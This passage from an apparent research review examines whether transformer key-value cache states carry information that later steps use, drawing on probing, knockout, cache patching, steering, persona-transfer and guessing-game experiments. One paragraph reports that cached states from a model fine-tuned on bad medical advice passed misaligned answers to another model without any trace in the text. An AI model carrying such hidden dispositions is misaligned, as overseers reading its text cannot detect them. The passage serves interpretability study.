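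Zhou and colleagues compared three ways of treating the cache entries after the hidden sentence: keeping them unchanged, moving them together to close the gap, or rebuilding them in their old positions with the sentence hidden. Moving them served as a control, because deleting text normally changes both the positions and the contents of later entries. The figures are percentages of correct answers.

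| Model | Historical: kept | Historical: moved | Historical: rebuilt | Current: kept | Current: rebuilt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 74.0 | 74.0 | 32.7 | 86.3 | 93.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 80.2 | 81.3 | 60.3 | 66.3 | 69.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 82.3 | 82.2 | 44.8 | 84.2 | 95.7 |

The rebuilt states harmed only the historical answers. The current answers improved, clearly in the two Qwen models and within the margin of error in Llama. If the rebuilt states were merely unfamiliar, both kinds of answer should have got worse. The original entries had evidently kept the link between Abe Sapien and Dark Horse Comics, which helped with questions about the past and interfered with questions about the present. In a closely related comparison, which deleted the old facts and recomputed the rest, almost all of the historical loss came from cases where the correct answer was still in the visible text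 but the models had lost the connection that identified it.

This makes lost information the more likely explanation for at least part of the 15-point drop in *MEMENTO*. The models and the task were different, so this does not show how much of the drop came from lost information.

### Information that outlives its source

DeLise and Cromelin (2026), in *Thinking Outside the Box*, avoided the problem of unfamiliar recomputed states by using a sliding window. They gave five open-weight models a cache of 512 positions. Each new token pushed out the oldest entry, and the remaining entries stayed as first computed. For comparison, the same models recomputed their states from the last 512 tokens, given as an ordinary prompt. Here the recomputed states were familiar and the rolling cache was unusual, so unfamiliarity should have put the cache at a disadvantage.

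Each test stated a secret code, continued with filler and then asked for the code. The researchers compared the model's scores for four possible answers, so guessing would be right 25 per cent of the time. In one version, a long phrase introduced the code. When that phrase had dropped out of the window and the code was the first token left, the models averaged 96 per cent with the rolling cache and 40 per cent with the recomputed window. The code was visible in both conditions, but only the rolling cache held an entry for it that the model had computed just after reading the phrase that introduced it as the secret.

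In a harder version of the test, the code's own entry had gone too, so that only later entries could supply it. With a short introductory phrase, and just after the entry became inaccessible, the rolling cache gave these results:

| Model | Correct answers (per cent) |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 32 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 47 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 82 |
| Mistral 7B | 97 |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 100 |

With L layers and a window of W positions, information passing from layer to layer can travel at most L(W − 1) tokens, or 16,352 for a 32-layer model with this cache. A path exists over that distance, but most of the models made poor use of it. In the hardest test, an early instruction defined the secret as whatever followed a certain marker. At least 512 tokens of filler came next, so the instruction had left the window before the marker and the code appeared. The code then left the window too. Muse Glimmer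 still averaged 63 per cent and Mistral 40, while the other three were close to chance.

Muse Glimmer and Mistral are also the two models whose published designs include sliding-window attention. Training with such windows may teach a model to pass information forward, but the five models differ in size, training data and numerical precision, so DeLise and Cromelin treat this as a hypothesis. To test it, they suggest training matched models with and without a rolling cache.

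The code changed from trial to trial, and the successful models' answers changed with it, although no text they could still access contained it. So the code itself was informing the model's choice when it answered, which is more than an earlier passage having some influence. A defender of the record view can still trace the code to a sentence in the full text, but the model could no longer reread that sentence. DeLise and Cromelin measured only answers, so their results don't show which of the 512 remaining entries carried the code or in what form.

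## How can an experiment show what the stored states contribute?

DeLise and Cromelin's rolling-cache tests did not show which cache entries carried the code. To answer a question like that, researchers have to measure or change the model's internal states, which they do in four main ways. A probe can show that information is present. Blocking attention between two positions can show that the model depends on that route. Replacing cached entries can show that the model uses a particular piece of information. Adding a vector can narrow the cause to one direction in the activations, though it produces a more artificial state.

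### Decoding information with a probe

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether the cache entries of a later sentence contain the running total of a bill. They run the model on several thousand bills with different totals, record the entries at that sentence, train a probe on most of the records and test it on the rest. If the probe predicts the total better than chance, the entries carry information about the total. To probe for an object, the researcher would train the probe to predict whether a calculation took place earlier instead of what its result was.

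A probe can also succeed by memorising labels. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes the usual check, a control task in which researchers give each word a random label and train the probe again. If the probe scored 90 per cent on the real labels and 88 per cent on the random ones, its score on the real labels would be poor evidence about the model.

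Probes can show at which layer information becomes readable. Li's models combined a rule with an order's status while processing the prompt, and Li probed each layer to see when this happened. In three models, the decision became readable at later tokens about a third of the way up the layers. The position that had to state the decision reached it only about three quarters of the way up. This delay would be expected if that position drew on those tokens.

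But a model does not necessarily use the information a probe can read from it. In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026), probes of transformers trained on nested brackets recovered the nesting depth, the distance between brackets, and which open bracket came last. Erasing the first two had almost no effect on performance, but blocking attention to the last open bracket destroyed it. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) splits a true/false probe for the language model Gemma-2-9B into many small features. Deleting features that mattered to both the probe and the model's behaviour flipped up to 27 per cent of outputs, compared with 6 per cent for features that mattered only to the probe and 1 per cent for random features.

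A model may also use information that a probe fails to read from its states. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports that, in an image model that counts objects, middle-layer states influenced the count even though probes could barely read it from them.

The remedy is to follow the probe with an intervention. If u is a vector of length one along which the total is decodable, the experimenter can remove that component from the activations h:

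h′ = h − (h·u)u

If the model then gets sums wrong in the way we would expect if it had lost a total, the use condition is met. But changing only one direction may be too narrow a test. Li found a single feature that perfectly separated the two possible decisions, yet setting it to its opposite value changed almost nothing. Changing the top 30 features together produced 54 per cent of the full effect.

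### Blocking attention to chosen positions

*Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (2023) introduced attention knockout. The experimenter records the model's probabilities for the answer, then chooses which positions will lose access to which earlier positions, and in which layers. The software blocks those connections the way the causal mask blocks later positions. *Back to the Question* (2026) specifies that the model's weights and all other connections stay the same. The experimenter then runs the model again and compares the probabilities.

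A knockout also raises the remaining attention weights, because they must add up to one. If three positions have weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, blocking the first raises the other two to 0.73 and 0.27, so the model loses one value and receives three times as much of the others. To account for this side effect, *Deneb-Vritra* (2026) compares ten kinds of connection within the same layers, and Zhou and colleagues compared each mask with one that hid the same number of tokens in a neutral note.

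A knockout also removes everything the blocked positions hold. In one of Zhou and colleagues' tasks, a record gave a duration of 12 hours, and a later record changed the number to 18 but referred back to the first for the unit. Hiding the first record made all eight models favour the new value more strongly over the old one, but six gave fewer complete answers, some because they left out the unit and others because they did not stop after answering. Hiding only the old number preserved all 60 complete answers in every model. If the experimenters had hidden only the whole record and measured only completeness, they might have concluded that the models needed the old number.

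The timing of the block also matters. Later entries still carry traces of the blocked sentence if the block applies only while the model answers, but they never receive the information if it also applies during prefill. *Thought Anchors* (2025) blocks all attention to one sentence of a model's reasoning and measures how far the probabilities of later tokens move. A large shift shows that the sentence had an influence, but not which information in it mattered or whether the model represented it as something it had written earlier.

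### Replacing cached keys and values

Replacement can meet the condition of matching change, which requires the output to fit the new information. The procedure has four steps:

1. Write two contexts with the same number of tokens that differ in one piece of information.
2. Run the model on both and keep both caches.
3. Copy the entries at chosen positions and layers from one run, the donor, into the other, the recipient.
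4. Continue from the same next token and compare the result with both unaltered runs.

Researchers often express the result as a fraction of the difference between the two runs:

recovery = (m_patched − m_recipient) / (m_donor − m_recipient)

Here m measures how strongly the model prefers the donor's answer. If m is −4 in the recipient, 6 in the donor and 3.5 after the swap, the swap has closed 7.5 of the 10-point gap, so recovery is 0.75. Li used this measure to locate the stored decision. In Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B, copying the eight most influential later positions gave a recovery of 0.74 to 0.79, compared with at most 0.035 for eight random ones. On Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B, with a slightly different task, eight random positions gave about 0.5, so the decision was less concentrated in those models.

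Swapping stored states may show only that they influence the output. In *Stage-Replay Divergence Follows the KV Cache*, Lorup (2026) built two caches from identical tokens, one token by token and the other in a single pass, so that they differed only through rounding in 16-bit arithmetic. In a 14-billion-parameter model, this changed 166 of 200 continuations. Lorup then exchanged the caches in both directions, and every continuation that had differed followed the donor cache, in 24 of 24 cases and then in 43 of 43 with a later version of the model. Where the two caches already gave the same text, the exchange never produced a third version. This is expected from the architecture, since a decoding step uses only the latest token and the cache. The model had not read or worked out anything different in the two runs, so these results are not evidence of content. A test for content needs a donor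 cache that differs in a known piece of information, and an output that fits that information. To test for an object, the donor cache should differ in where the information came from, such as whether the user supplied a total or the model calculated it.

### Adding a vector to cached states

In *KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs* (2025), Belitsky, Kopiczko and colleagues made small models reason more explicitly by editing the cache once, before they began to answer. They wrote pairs of prompts that contained the same worked examples with and without the reasoning steps, recorded the key and value at the last token of each prompt, and averaged the differences. They then added these averages, s_K and s_V, to the stored key and value at the corresponding position of a new prompt:

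k* = k + c_K s_K,  v* = v + c_V s_V

The numbers c_K and c_V set the strength of the edits. Adding to a key changes that position's score by c_K q·s_K/√d, and so changes its attention weight, a. Adding to a value changes the head's weighted sum of values by a c_V s_V, so it has almost no effect if later queries give that position little weight.

The edit raised Llama-3.2-3B's score on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, from 74.3 to 79.3 per cent, but lowered its score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 68.5 to 67.2 per cent. *Knowledge Packs* (2026) reports a similar experiment on style that changed only the values. In two models, editing the middle third of the layers worked as well as editing all of them.

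Such results show that later steps respond to a direction in the stored states, but not that ordinary text produces that direction or that the model normally relies on it. The evidence for content would be stronger if adding a vector representing the difference between 21 and 24 made the model write 38 instead of 35, and a different vector produced a different correct sum. In concept injection, researchers also add a vector, but they then ask the model about its own state, so this tests self-report.

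### A two-by-two design

An experimenter can separate the record view from the state view by making the text and the stored states disagree. The design divides the cache into the entries at the sentence that states a fact, which the model can go back to, and the entries at later sentences, which hold whatever the model has since computed from that fact. Replacing the whole cache would not distinguish the two views, because the model has no other access to the earlier text and would have to follow the new states.

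Suppose one sentence of a bill gives the total so far as 21 in version A and 24 in version B, and the next several sentences are identical in both. The experimenter takes the stored entries for the first sentence from a run on either version, and those for the later sentences from a run on either version. The experimenter then presents the last item, 14, and asks for the sum. An answer of 35 follows A, and 38 follows B. Each row below gives the share of answers that are 38 under one possible pattern, using invented percentages.

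| Pattern | Sentence A, later states A | Sentence A, later states B | Sentence B, later states A | Sentence B, later states B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model goes back to the sentence | 2 | 4 | 96 | 98 |
| Model uses the later states | 2 | 96 | 4 | 98 |
| Both contribute | 2 | 41 | 59 | 98 |
| Mismatch disrupts the model | 2 | 6 | 7 | 98 |

The effect of the later states is the average change from switching them while the sentence stays the same. When both contribute, this effect is ((41 − 2) + (98 − 59))/2, or 39 points, and the corresponding effect of the sentence is 57 points. The experimenter would still have to look at individual bills, because these averages don't show whether the model combines both sources every time or uses one source for some bills and the other for the rest. In the last row, many answers in the two mixed conditions would be neither 35 nor 38. This would suggest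 that the mixture is too strange for the model to handle, so the experiment would not show which source it normally uses.

If all four percentages were about the same, the model would not be using the total from either source. It might be adding up the original items again, so the items should not appear in the text.

If the 14 came before the swapped entries, the donor states could already contain the answer, 38, and the model could just copy it. Because the 14 comes last, the causal mask guarantees that those entries contain no information about it. If the answer is 38 when the item is 14, and 33 when it is 9, the model must be adding the item to a stored total of 24, and that total is then a content of the step that does the addition.

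The same layout can test for an object. Both versions would state a total of 21, but the user supplies it in A and the model calculates it in B. The final question is who worked out the total. If the answer changes with the later states, those states carry information about the total's origin, and the model uses that information.

Li's false-decision test is a real case of the two sources disagreeing, and its results resemble the second row. The models followed the later entries almost completely, with recoveries between 0.98 and 1.02. However, the result depends on the task. When the model only had to look up and repeat a value, the value's own entries accounted for 25 to 63 per cent of the effect.

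Loos and Eberle (2026), in *KV-Cache Patching*, crossed caches with weights instead. They trained three models of 4 to 8 billion parameters on twelve narrow behaviours. Then, keeping the prompt the same, they had the original model write from the trained model's cache and the trained model write from the original's. Some behaviours, such as always answering in German, mostly passed to the original model with the cache and mostly disappeared from the trained model when it used the original's cache. Skills such as extracting records into a fixed format mostly stayed with the weights. After training on bad medical advice, one model gave misaligned answers 7.2 per cent of the time. The original model never did so from its own cache, but did so 4.8 per cent of the time when it wrote from the trained model's cache, including the entries for the answer so far. Stored states can thus carry a disposition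 that the text does not mention, in a form that another set of weights can use.

### Replacing a persona

Sun, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *K/V-Cache Interventions Dissociate Representation Alignment from Persona Expression ...*, tried to transfer a whole character. They told Llama-3.1-8B to be Nurse Reyes, a terse emergency-room veteran, and asked why a sourdough starter had died. In a separate run, they told it to be Priya, an anxious recent graduate of a coding course, asked the same question and recorded the cache at every step. They then ran the nurse again and, after each forward pass, overwrote the nurse's cache with Priya's, either in all 32 layers (numbered 0 to 31) or in a band of them. They generated ten answers of up to 50 tokens in each condition.

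They measured the internal effect in two ways. First, they took the similarity of the cached values to Priya's and subtracted their similarity to the nurse's. Second, they compared the residual stream's distance at layer 28 from typical states of each persona, with a positive number meaning closer to Priya. To measure behaviour, they counted phrases typical of Priya, such as "um" and "oh no". They also divided the number of distinct words by the total number of words, which gives a low figure for repetitive text.

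| Cache intervention | Value alignment | Layer 28 | Priya phrases per 100 words | Distinct words / all words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All layers replaced | 0.94 | +3.96 | 24.8 | 0.65 |
| Layers 1–8 replaced | 0.91 | −1.38 | 0.3 | 0.85 |
| Layers 9–20 replaced | 0.89 | +3.83 | 15.5 | 0.77 |
| Layers 21–31 replaced | 0.84 | +4.09 | 10.5 | 0.39 |
| Nurse's entries shuffled | −0.07 | −1.33 | 0.3 | 0.88 |
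| Nurse's entries shifted by one | −0.06 | −1.52 | 0.3 | 0.85 |

The alignment figures are for the replaced layers, except in the first row and the last two, where they are for layers 9 to 20. Only the middle-band replacement produced many Priya phrases without much repetition. Full replacement produced more, but the text fell into loops such as "three months, three months, three months". Replacing each third of the middle band separately, four layers at a time, produced 0.5, 5.6 and 6.2 phrases, so no single group accounted for the whole effect. Mixing in 25 or 50 per cent of Priya's entries produced 0.6 and 3.2 phrases respectively.

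Sun and colleagues conclude that internal alignment is a poor predictor of behaviour. The high value alignment figures are weak support for this because, as the experimenters acknowledge, they follow from replacing the values with Priya's. Still, the model kept answering like the nurse when the early band's entries were exactly Priya's, so those entries alone were not enough to make it answer like Priya. The layer 28 measure is better evidence, since three conditions scored almost the same on it but produced very different text. This measure also depends partly on the intervention, because layer 28 lies inside the late band and its state is partly built from replaced values.

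The shuffled and shifted entries all belonged to the nurse, so Priya's absence is unsurprising. The experiment does not show whether Priya's entries would have failed out of order. Shuffling and shifting the entries may even have changed very little. Llama marks position by rotating each key, and Li notes that the usual software stores keys already rotated. Attention adds up weighted values, and a sum does not depend on the order of its terms, so if each key moved together with its value, the head's output would have stayed the same. Positions matter when the rotation is wrong. In *Knowledge Packs*, joining separately built caches without correcting the positions lowered accuracy on two-step questions from 84.0 to 78.0 per cent, and correcting them raised it to 84.5.

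A more serious problem is that Priya's cache also contained entries for the words Priya had written. Those entries, rather than her instructions, might have caused the nurse run to produce text in her manner. Sun and colleagues therefore ran both personas in step over the same sequence of tokens, so that the two caches differed only because of the instructions. They then copied Priya's entries into the nurse run again.

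| Layers replaced | Layer 28, original | Layer 28, same tokens | Priya phrases, same tokens | Distinct words / all words, same tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–8 | −1.38 | −1.09 | 0.0 | 0.82 |
| 9–20 | +3.83 | +3.60 | 10.7 | 0.60 |
| 21–31 | +4.09 | +2.42 | 9.2 | 0.38 |
| All | +3.96 | +2.83 | 3.3 | 0.57 |

The shift at layer 28 remained under this control and was nearly as large as before in the middle band, so imported words cannot fully explain it. The effect on behaviour shrank more. With full replacement, Priya phrases fell from about 22 to 3.3 per 100 words, counted the same way. This suggests that much of the earlier effect came from her words, although the procedure also made the text less fluent. The control is also limited because the shared tokens came from a run that the intervention had already affected.

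The study shows that stored states from the middle layers influence how the model writes, in addition to any influence from the tokens they accompany. It is weaker evidence that the persona is a content of the model's present processing, because many of the phrases are hesitations and apologies, which broken text might contain for other reasons. The study also covers only one model, one pair of personas and one question.

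### States the model would not reach by itself

Replacing only some layers, as in the persona experiment, creates a combination of states that no ordinary run would produce. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this geometrically. Suppose all natural states lie within a circle of radius r. Taking the first coordinate from the point (r, 0) and the second from the point (0, r) gives (r, r), which is outside the circle, at a distance of r√2 from the centre. This can be harmless if the difference doesn't affect later layers, but it is misleading if the new state activates a pathway that the model never normally uses and the model still gives the expected answer.

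Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested whether researchers can detect when an intervention succeeds through the wrong mechanism. In four language models, they planted extra pathways that stayed inactive on every ordinary test prompt, so they knew which interventions had succeeded through those pathways. Measuring the distance between the altered state and the nearest naturally occurring state did not help detect these cases. On a pronoun task, this measure ranked wrong-mechanism successes above genuine ones only 21 to 46 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

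Their own test keeps later neurons within the range they have in ordinary runs with the same answer, then measures how much of the decision disappears. It ranked the cases correctly 82 to 100 per cent of the time when the planted pathway pushed individual neurons out of their normal range. When every neuron stayed in range and only the combination was unusual, accuracy fell to between 39 and 70 per cent in the three larger models. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8 per cent of successful interventions relied on out-of-range activity. For one task in Qwen2.5-7B, about 30 per cent did, but only when the search for an intervention had to avoid the direction the model normally uses.

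Several checks reduce the problem, though no single one removes it. Experimenters can take replacement states from real runs instead of constructing them, and can copy a cache onto an identical one to confirm that the procedure changes nothing. *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States* (2026) compares each successful replacement with vectors of the same length that are turned progressively toward a random direction. If the random vectors worked as well, the information in the original state would not explain the success. Loos and Eberle also searched their outputs for endless repetition and found it in 17 to 41 per cent of answers in one condition. The model may have lost a skill in that condition only because it was broken in general.

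### Copies in other places

An intervention can also fail because the model has the same information in two places. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that when researchers disabled one attention layer, another partly compensated by contributing more. A small effect therefore doesn't prove that a component was unimportant. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) addresses this by disabling the main components first, then measuring which of the others have become important. According to *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026), some apparent compensation reflects components that already counteract each other in the intact model, and the result depends on whether the experimenter sets a component to zero or to its average.

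In a cache, the copies may also lie at later positions, so Li and colleagues point out that deleting a sentence's own entries does not erase its information. It is safest to replace every later entry first, confirm that this has an effect, and then narrow down the positions. Hiding a later entry made a difference when Zhou and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-70B, which had to answer from an updated record after an earlier conclusion had become outdated. The model gave 46 correct answers out of 50 when they hid only the old record, and all 50 when they also hid the old conclusion.

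## Can a result that was never written down survive to a later step?

DeLise and Cromelin's models had read the secret code before it left the window. A result that no token states is harder to study. Suppose a bill lists 9, 12 and 14 without a subtotal, and the model needs 21 to finish the sum. If it added 9 and 12 while reading them, it can retrieve 21 from its stored states. Otherwise it has to add them when it computes the total. It writes 35 in both cases, so the correct answer does not show which it did.

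Guessing games seem to avoid this problem. If a user asks a model to think of a number from 1 to 10, no later step can work out the number from the conversation. Consistent answers about the number would therefore seem to require a stored choice.

### Thinking of a number

Huang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models*, tested 17 models with such games, including versions of GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 and DeepSeek-R1. In the first game, the conversation asked the model to think of an integer from 1 to 10 and continued with a reply confirming that it had. Separate copies of the conversation then asked whether the number was 1, whether it was 2, and so on, 200 times each. A model that has settled on one number and answers honestly must satisfy

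Σᵢ P(yes | "Is it i?") = 1

Seven models answered "no" to all ten numbers in every trial, so their total was 0. Llama-3.1-8B reached 0.98 and the August 2024 version of GPT-4o reached 1.085, both close to the target of 1. GPT-4o's result was probably a coincidence, because its total was 2.18 when the range was 1 to 3 and 0.08 when it was 1 to 20.

The variation in GPT-4o's answers also counts against a stored choice. The text before the question was the same in every trial, so the cache was the same too, apart from rounding, and any number stored there would have been the same each time. Yet GPT-4o answered "yes" to 7 in 60.5 per cent of trials, to 6 in 20 per cent and to 8 in 12.5 per cent. This variation came from the random sampling of the answer. When Huang and colleagues reduced the randomness, "yes" to 7 rose to 89.5 per cent. The model is clearly biased towards 7, as people are, but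 that bias could arise when it processes the question.

The second game tested GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. Each had to think of an object and answer up to 250 comparison questions, such as whether the object was heavier than an elephant. GPT-4o-mini contradicted itself in all 200 games, after 41 questions on average, and GPT-4o did so in 86.5 per cent of games. GPT-4o still failed in 72.5 per cent of games when Huang and colleagues named the object at every step and supplied the correct rankings. Much of the difficulty must have been in the comparisons, so this game is weak evidence about memory.

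The third game was a mind-reading trick. The model is told to think of four numbers, then to copy, move and remove them in steps that guarantee the last number left equals one set aside earlier. Without written reasoning, 11 models named matching numbers in 0 to 26 per cent of 150 trials. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons in text before answering, succeeded in every trial, and o3-mini in 96.7 per cent. Both can write the numbers down in their reasoning, so they could have succeeded without relying on an unwritten result. A model can also pass by naming the same popular number twice, and two thirds of o1-mini's correct answers involved a 7.

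### Newer models and deleted reasoning

*LLMs Can't Play Hangman* (Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues, 2026) used a stricter test on newer reasoning models from the GPT-OSS and Qwen3 families. The model hosted Hangman, a game in which a player guesses the letters of a secret word. After four turns, the researchers split the conversation into several branches. In one branch they asked for the word, and in each of the others they asked whether it was a particular candidate that fitted all the answers so far. To pass, the model had to confirm the word it had revealed in the first branch and reject the other candidates.

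The four models passed in 2 to 12 per cent of 50 games when the software deleted their private reasoning after each turn, and in 82 to 98 per cent when it kept the reasoning. In a similar game, where the model played a patient with an undisclosed illness, keeping the reasoning raised the pass rates from 2–26 per cent to 16–82 per cent.

Baldelli and colleagues also tried Hangman on commercial services in November 2025. In the first turn, a summary of Gemini 3's reasoning showed that it had chosen "galaxy". In the next turn, its reply said that the word contained no A, and the summary gave the word as "jungle". The model had written down its first choice, but the service had removed it. If a service also rebuilds the cache from the visible conversation, any later states that still carried the word are lost too. Failures like this one depend on what the software keeps, so they don't show what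 a transformer's stored states could carry. In the *MEMENTO* experiments, a probe could still recover a passcode from later cache entries after the software had deleted the reasoning that contained it.

Newer products still fail to stay consistent about a number they claim to have picked. In *Remembering a Number Without Revealing It*, Kocakir and Ugurdag (2026) report playing five games of Bulls-and-Cows with ChatGPT Voice on 26 November 2026. The host, here ChatGPT, picks a five-digit number with no repeated digits. After each guess, it reports how many digits are in the right place and how many belong elsewhere in the number. A program tracked which of the 27,216 possible numbers fitted every answer. ChatGPT claimed to have picked a number in all five games and contradicted itself in all five, between the fourth and seventh guesses. In one game, its first six answers left 73685 as the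 only possibility, but when the player guessed 73685, ChatGPT replied that only two digits were correct.

### What an unwritten choice would have to be

Baldelli and colleagues offer a proof that a host needs private memory. Suppose two words, s and s′, both fit the public conversation H, and some question has a different correct answer for each word. A model that can use only H gives the same distribution of answers whichever word is the secret, so it can't be right in both cases.

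The proof rules out a secret chosen independently of the conversation, but not one that the model derives from it. A model that always settled on "planet" after a particular opening could answer every question consistently, and a player who knew only the rules could not deduce the word.

The cache can hold a decision that was never written down if the text determines that decision. Li's models, for example, stored a decision about whether to cancel an order, even though no token in the prompt stated it. Kocakir and Ugurdag argue that if a model decides on a number without writing it, the decision leaves no trace in the hardware, because the tokens determine the cache. Their argument holds for a random choice but not for one that the text determines.

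Consistent play would not prove that a choice exists, either. Kocakir and Ugurdag describe a host that never settles on a number. For each guess, it draws a random number from those that still fit its earlier answers, scores the guess against that number and then forgets it. This host never contradicts itself, and its games have exactly the same probabilities as an honest host's. But it must work through the whole history at every turn. In simulations, a host that respected the history on 95 per cent of turns still contradicted itself in 12 per cent of games.

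So the games are good evidence that these systems do not reliably commit to an arbitrary choice. The games do not show whether stored states can carry an unwritten result that follows from the text.

### Planning a rhyme

In 2024, researchers debated why a model's states would contain information about words it hasn't written yet. Training might teach the model to compute something at one position only for use at later ones, or the information that helps predict the next token might also happen to help later. That year, Jenner and colleagues found that a chess-playing network had learned to look ahead.

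Rhyme makes the question testable in language models, because a poet who plans chooses the last word of a line before writing the rest. In 2025, Anthropic studied a couplet by its model Claude 3.5 Haiku in which the first line ends in "grab it" and the second in "rabbit". The researchers found that features (components of the activations that stand for particular concepts) for possible rhyming words were already active at the line break, before the second line began. They had expected the model to write word by word without much forethought. When they suppressed the features for the planned word and added those for another, the line ended differently. The same change at other positions had no effect.

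This is direct evidence that a model can use an unwritten word several steps after representing it. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) tested how common the mechanism is in the openly available Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families. In ordinary text, probes predicted a token eight places ahead no better than word frequencies alone. In couplets, where the rhyming word came about eight tokens after the line break on average, probes at the line break predicted it far better. The states therefore carry this kind of advance information when the task requires it, but not in general.

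Ma and Rui then replaced the activations at one position with those from a couplet with a different rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B, replacing them at the line break in layer 33 gave the second line the new rhyme in 63 per cent of samples. Replacing them at the last word of the first line worked in the early layers but lost most of its effect around layer 30. Five attention heads in layers 28 and 30 carried most of the rhyme information from that word to the line break. Substituting only what these heads carried changed the rhyme in 57 per cent of samples.

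In the other models, Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, probes could also read the rhyme at the line break, but replacing the activations there had almost no effect. Replacing them at the rhyming word had an effect in every layer. These models used the written word, not the information at the line break.

Even Gemma's result may not involve a planned word. The replacement changed the rhyme sound, which the first line already determines, and the model could have chosen a word with that sound only when it had to write one. *(How) Do LLMs Plan in One Forward Pass?* proposes a stricter definition, under which one representation must cause both the planned word and an earlier word that prepares for it. For example, a model that plans to write "accountant" should write "an" before it, and removing the representation should change the choice of "an". Some models met this standard in simple cases. In couplets,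 models often identified a rhyme early, but even large ones seldom planned far ahead. *What's the plan?* applies simpler tests to many models and finds that adding a vector can change the rhyme they write or the answer they give to a question.

### A running total that no token records

Counting identical items is more like the bill. Each item adds one to the total, but the total isn't written in any token. Dai and Fan (2026), in *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models*, asked 205 models to count repeated symbols in strings. Every model whose limit they could determine lost count at some length, typically around 50 items and at most 627.

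They then tested where the count was stored while the models could still count correctly. They replaced the activations for the last eight to twelve items with the corresponding activations from a string of a different length. The text of those items stayed the same, and more items followed. Suppose the model has read 20 items, the replacement activations come from a string of 26, and 5 more items follow. A model that uses the stored count should answer 31, while one that counts the text again should answer 25.

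Gpt-oss-20b's answers continued exactly from the replacement count in 10 of 13 cases, compared with 9 of 20 for gemma-4-26b and 7 of 18 for gpt-oss-120b. Replacing the states with others that represented the same count changed nothing. The cases where the answer continued from the replacement count meet the condition of matching change, because the model added the new items to a number that was false of its text. The unwritten total was therefore a content of the later step in those cases. For gemma-4-26b and gpt-oss-120b, they made up less than half of the total, which suggests that the replaced entries were often only part of what determined the answer.

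### Swapping the states of models that reason without words

Some researchers train models to run several "latent" reasoning steps before answering, which keeps intermediate results out of the text. At each step, the model feeds a vector from its last layer back into its first layer, where an ordinary model would receive a token. Results from late layers can therefore reach early layers at the next step, which the cache alone does not allow.

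Ding, Huang and Yang (2026), in *SCIT*, tested where these models keep their results. In one problem, Alice has 7 red balls and 8 blue ones and gives away 2 red ones, which leaves 13. In a second problem, she ends up with 11 red balls and 8 blue ones, which makes 19. The researchers ran both problems, copied states from the second run into the first and checked whether the model now preferred 19 among four possible answers.

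They distinguished the cache from the current state, h, the vector that the model uses to continue reasoning or produce its answer. The cache-only condition replaces the keys and values that the latent steps stored and leaves h unchanged. The cache-plus-current-state condition replaces both. If only the second condition worked, h alone might be carrying the result, so the researchers also tested a condition that replaced only h. The table gives the percentage of problems in which the model preferred the second problem's answer, for replacements after the fifth and sixth of six latent steps.

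| Model and step | Current state only | Cache only | Cache plus current state |
|---|---|---|---|
| CODI-GPT2, step 5 | 24.6 | 70.4 | 100 |
| CODI-GPT2, step 6 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Sim-CoT-GPT2, step 5 | 1.7 | 36.1 | 94.4 |
| Sim-CoT-GPT2, step 6 | 3.3 | 92.8 | 100 |

After the last step, the stored states were enough in CODI-GPT2, and the current state, h, made no difference. After the fifth step, the model still had one latent step to run, and in the cache-only condition it began that step from the old problem's h, which probably explains the lower success rate. Sim-CoT-GPT2 depended more on h. When values in the later layers were replaced and the model wrote its answer freely, it gave the new answer in 63.6 per cent of cases with the cache alone and 99.2 per cent with both the cache and h.

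The information was in the values. On one set of problems, replacing only CODI-GPT2's values after the last step always changed its preferred answer, while replacing only its keys never did. States from problems that shared just part of the calculation produced the new answer in 0.6 per cent of freely written replies, compared with 97.8 per cent for states from the full calculation. States from a different problem with the same final answer were also much less effective, which suggests that the states held more than a finished answer.

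The result may not generalise far. Ding and colleagues trained three new models in the style of CODI-GPT2 that solved the problems well, but replacing their latent entries worked in only 21 to 43 per cent of cases. In models with 8 billion parameters, replacing the latent entries had no effect on the arithmetic problems, whereas replacing the prompt's entries always changed the answer, even when this was done before the latent steps began. The researchers could not tell whether these larger models finished the calculation while processing the problem or used its numbers again when producing the answer.

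### Why a subtotal may last when a secret does not

The negative and positive results concern different kinds of information. The text determines a subtotal, a count and a rhyme sound, and each helps the model predict later words. During training, an error at a later token also adjusts the computations at the earlier positions it attended to. Training can therefore reward a model for working out a subtotal early and storing it where later steps can use it.

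Training gives no such reward for committing to a secret number, because doing so makes the model's predictions worse on average. When a person in the training text has thought of a number, the earlier words usually do not reveal it, so the best prediction spreads probability over all the candidates. If ten numbers are equally likely, an even spread has an expected loss of log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits. A model that puts 91 per cent on one number and 1 per cent on each of the others has an expected loss of about 6.0 bits.

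As the game goes on, the best prediction excludes the numbers that conflict with earlier answers and leaves the rest possible. Kocakir and Ugurdag's host without a number plays this way. Even a perfect predictor of honest games would not need to store a choice. Real models contradict themselves because they apply the earlier answers imperfectly. Further training that rewarded consistent hosting might produce a stored choice, but Kocakir and Ugurdag leave open whether models can learn to maintain one.

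### Telling retrieval from recomputation

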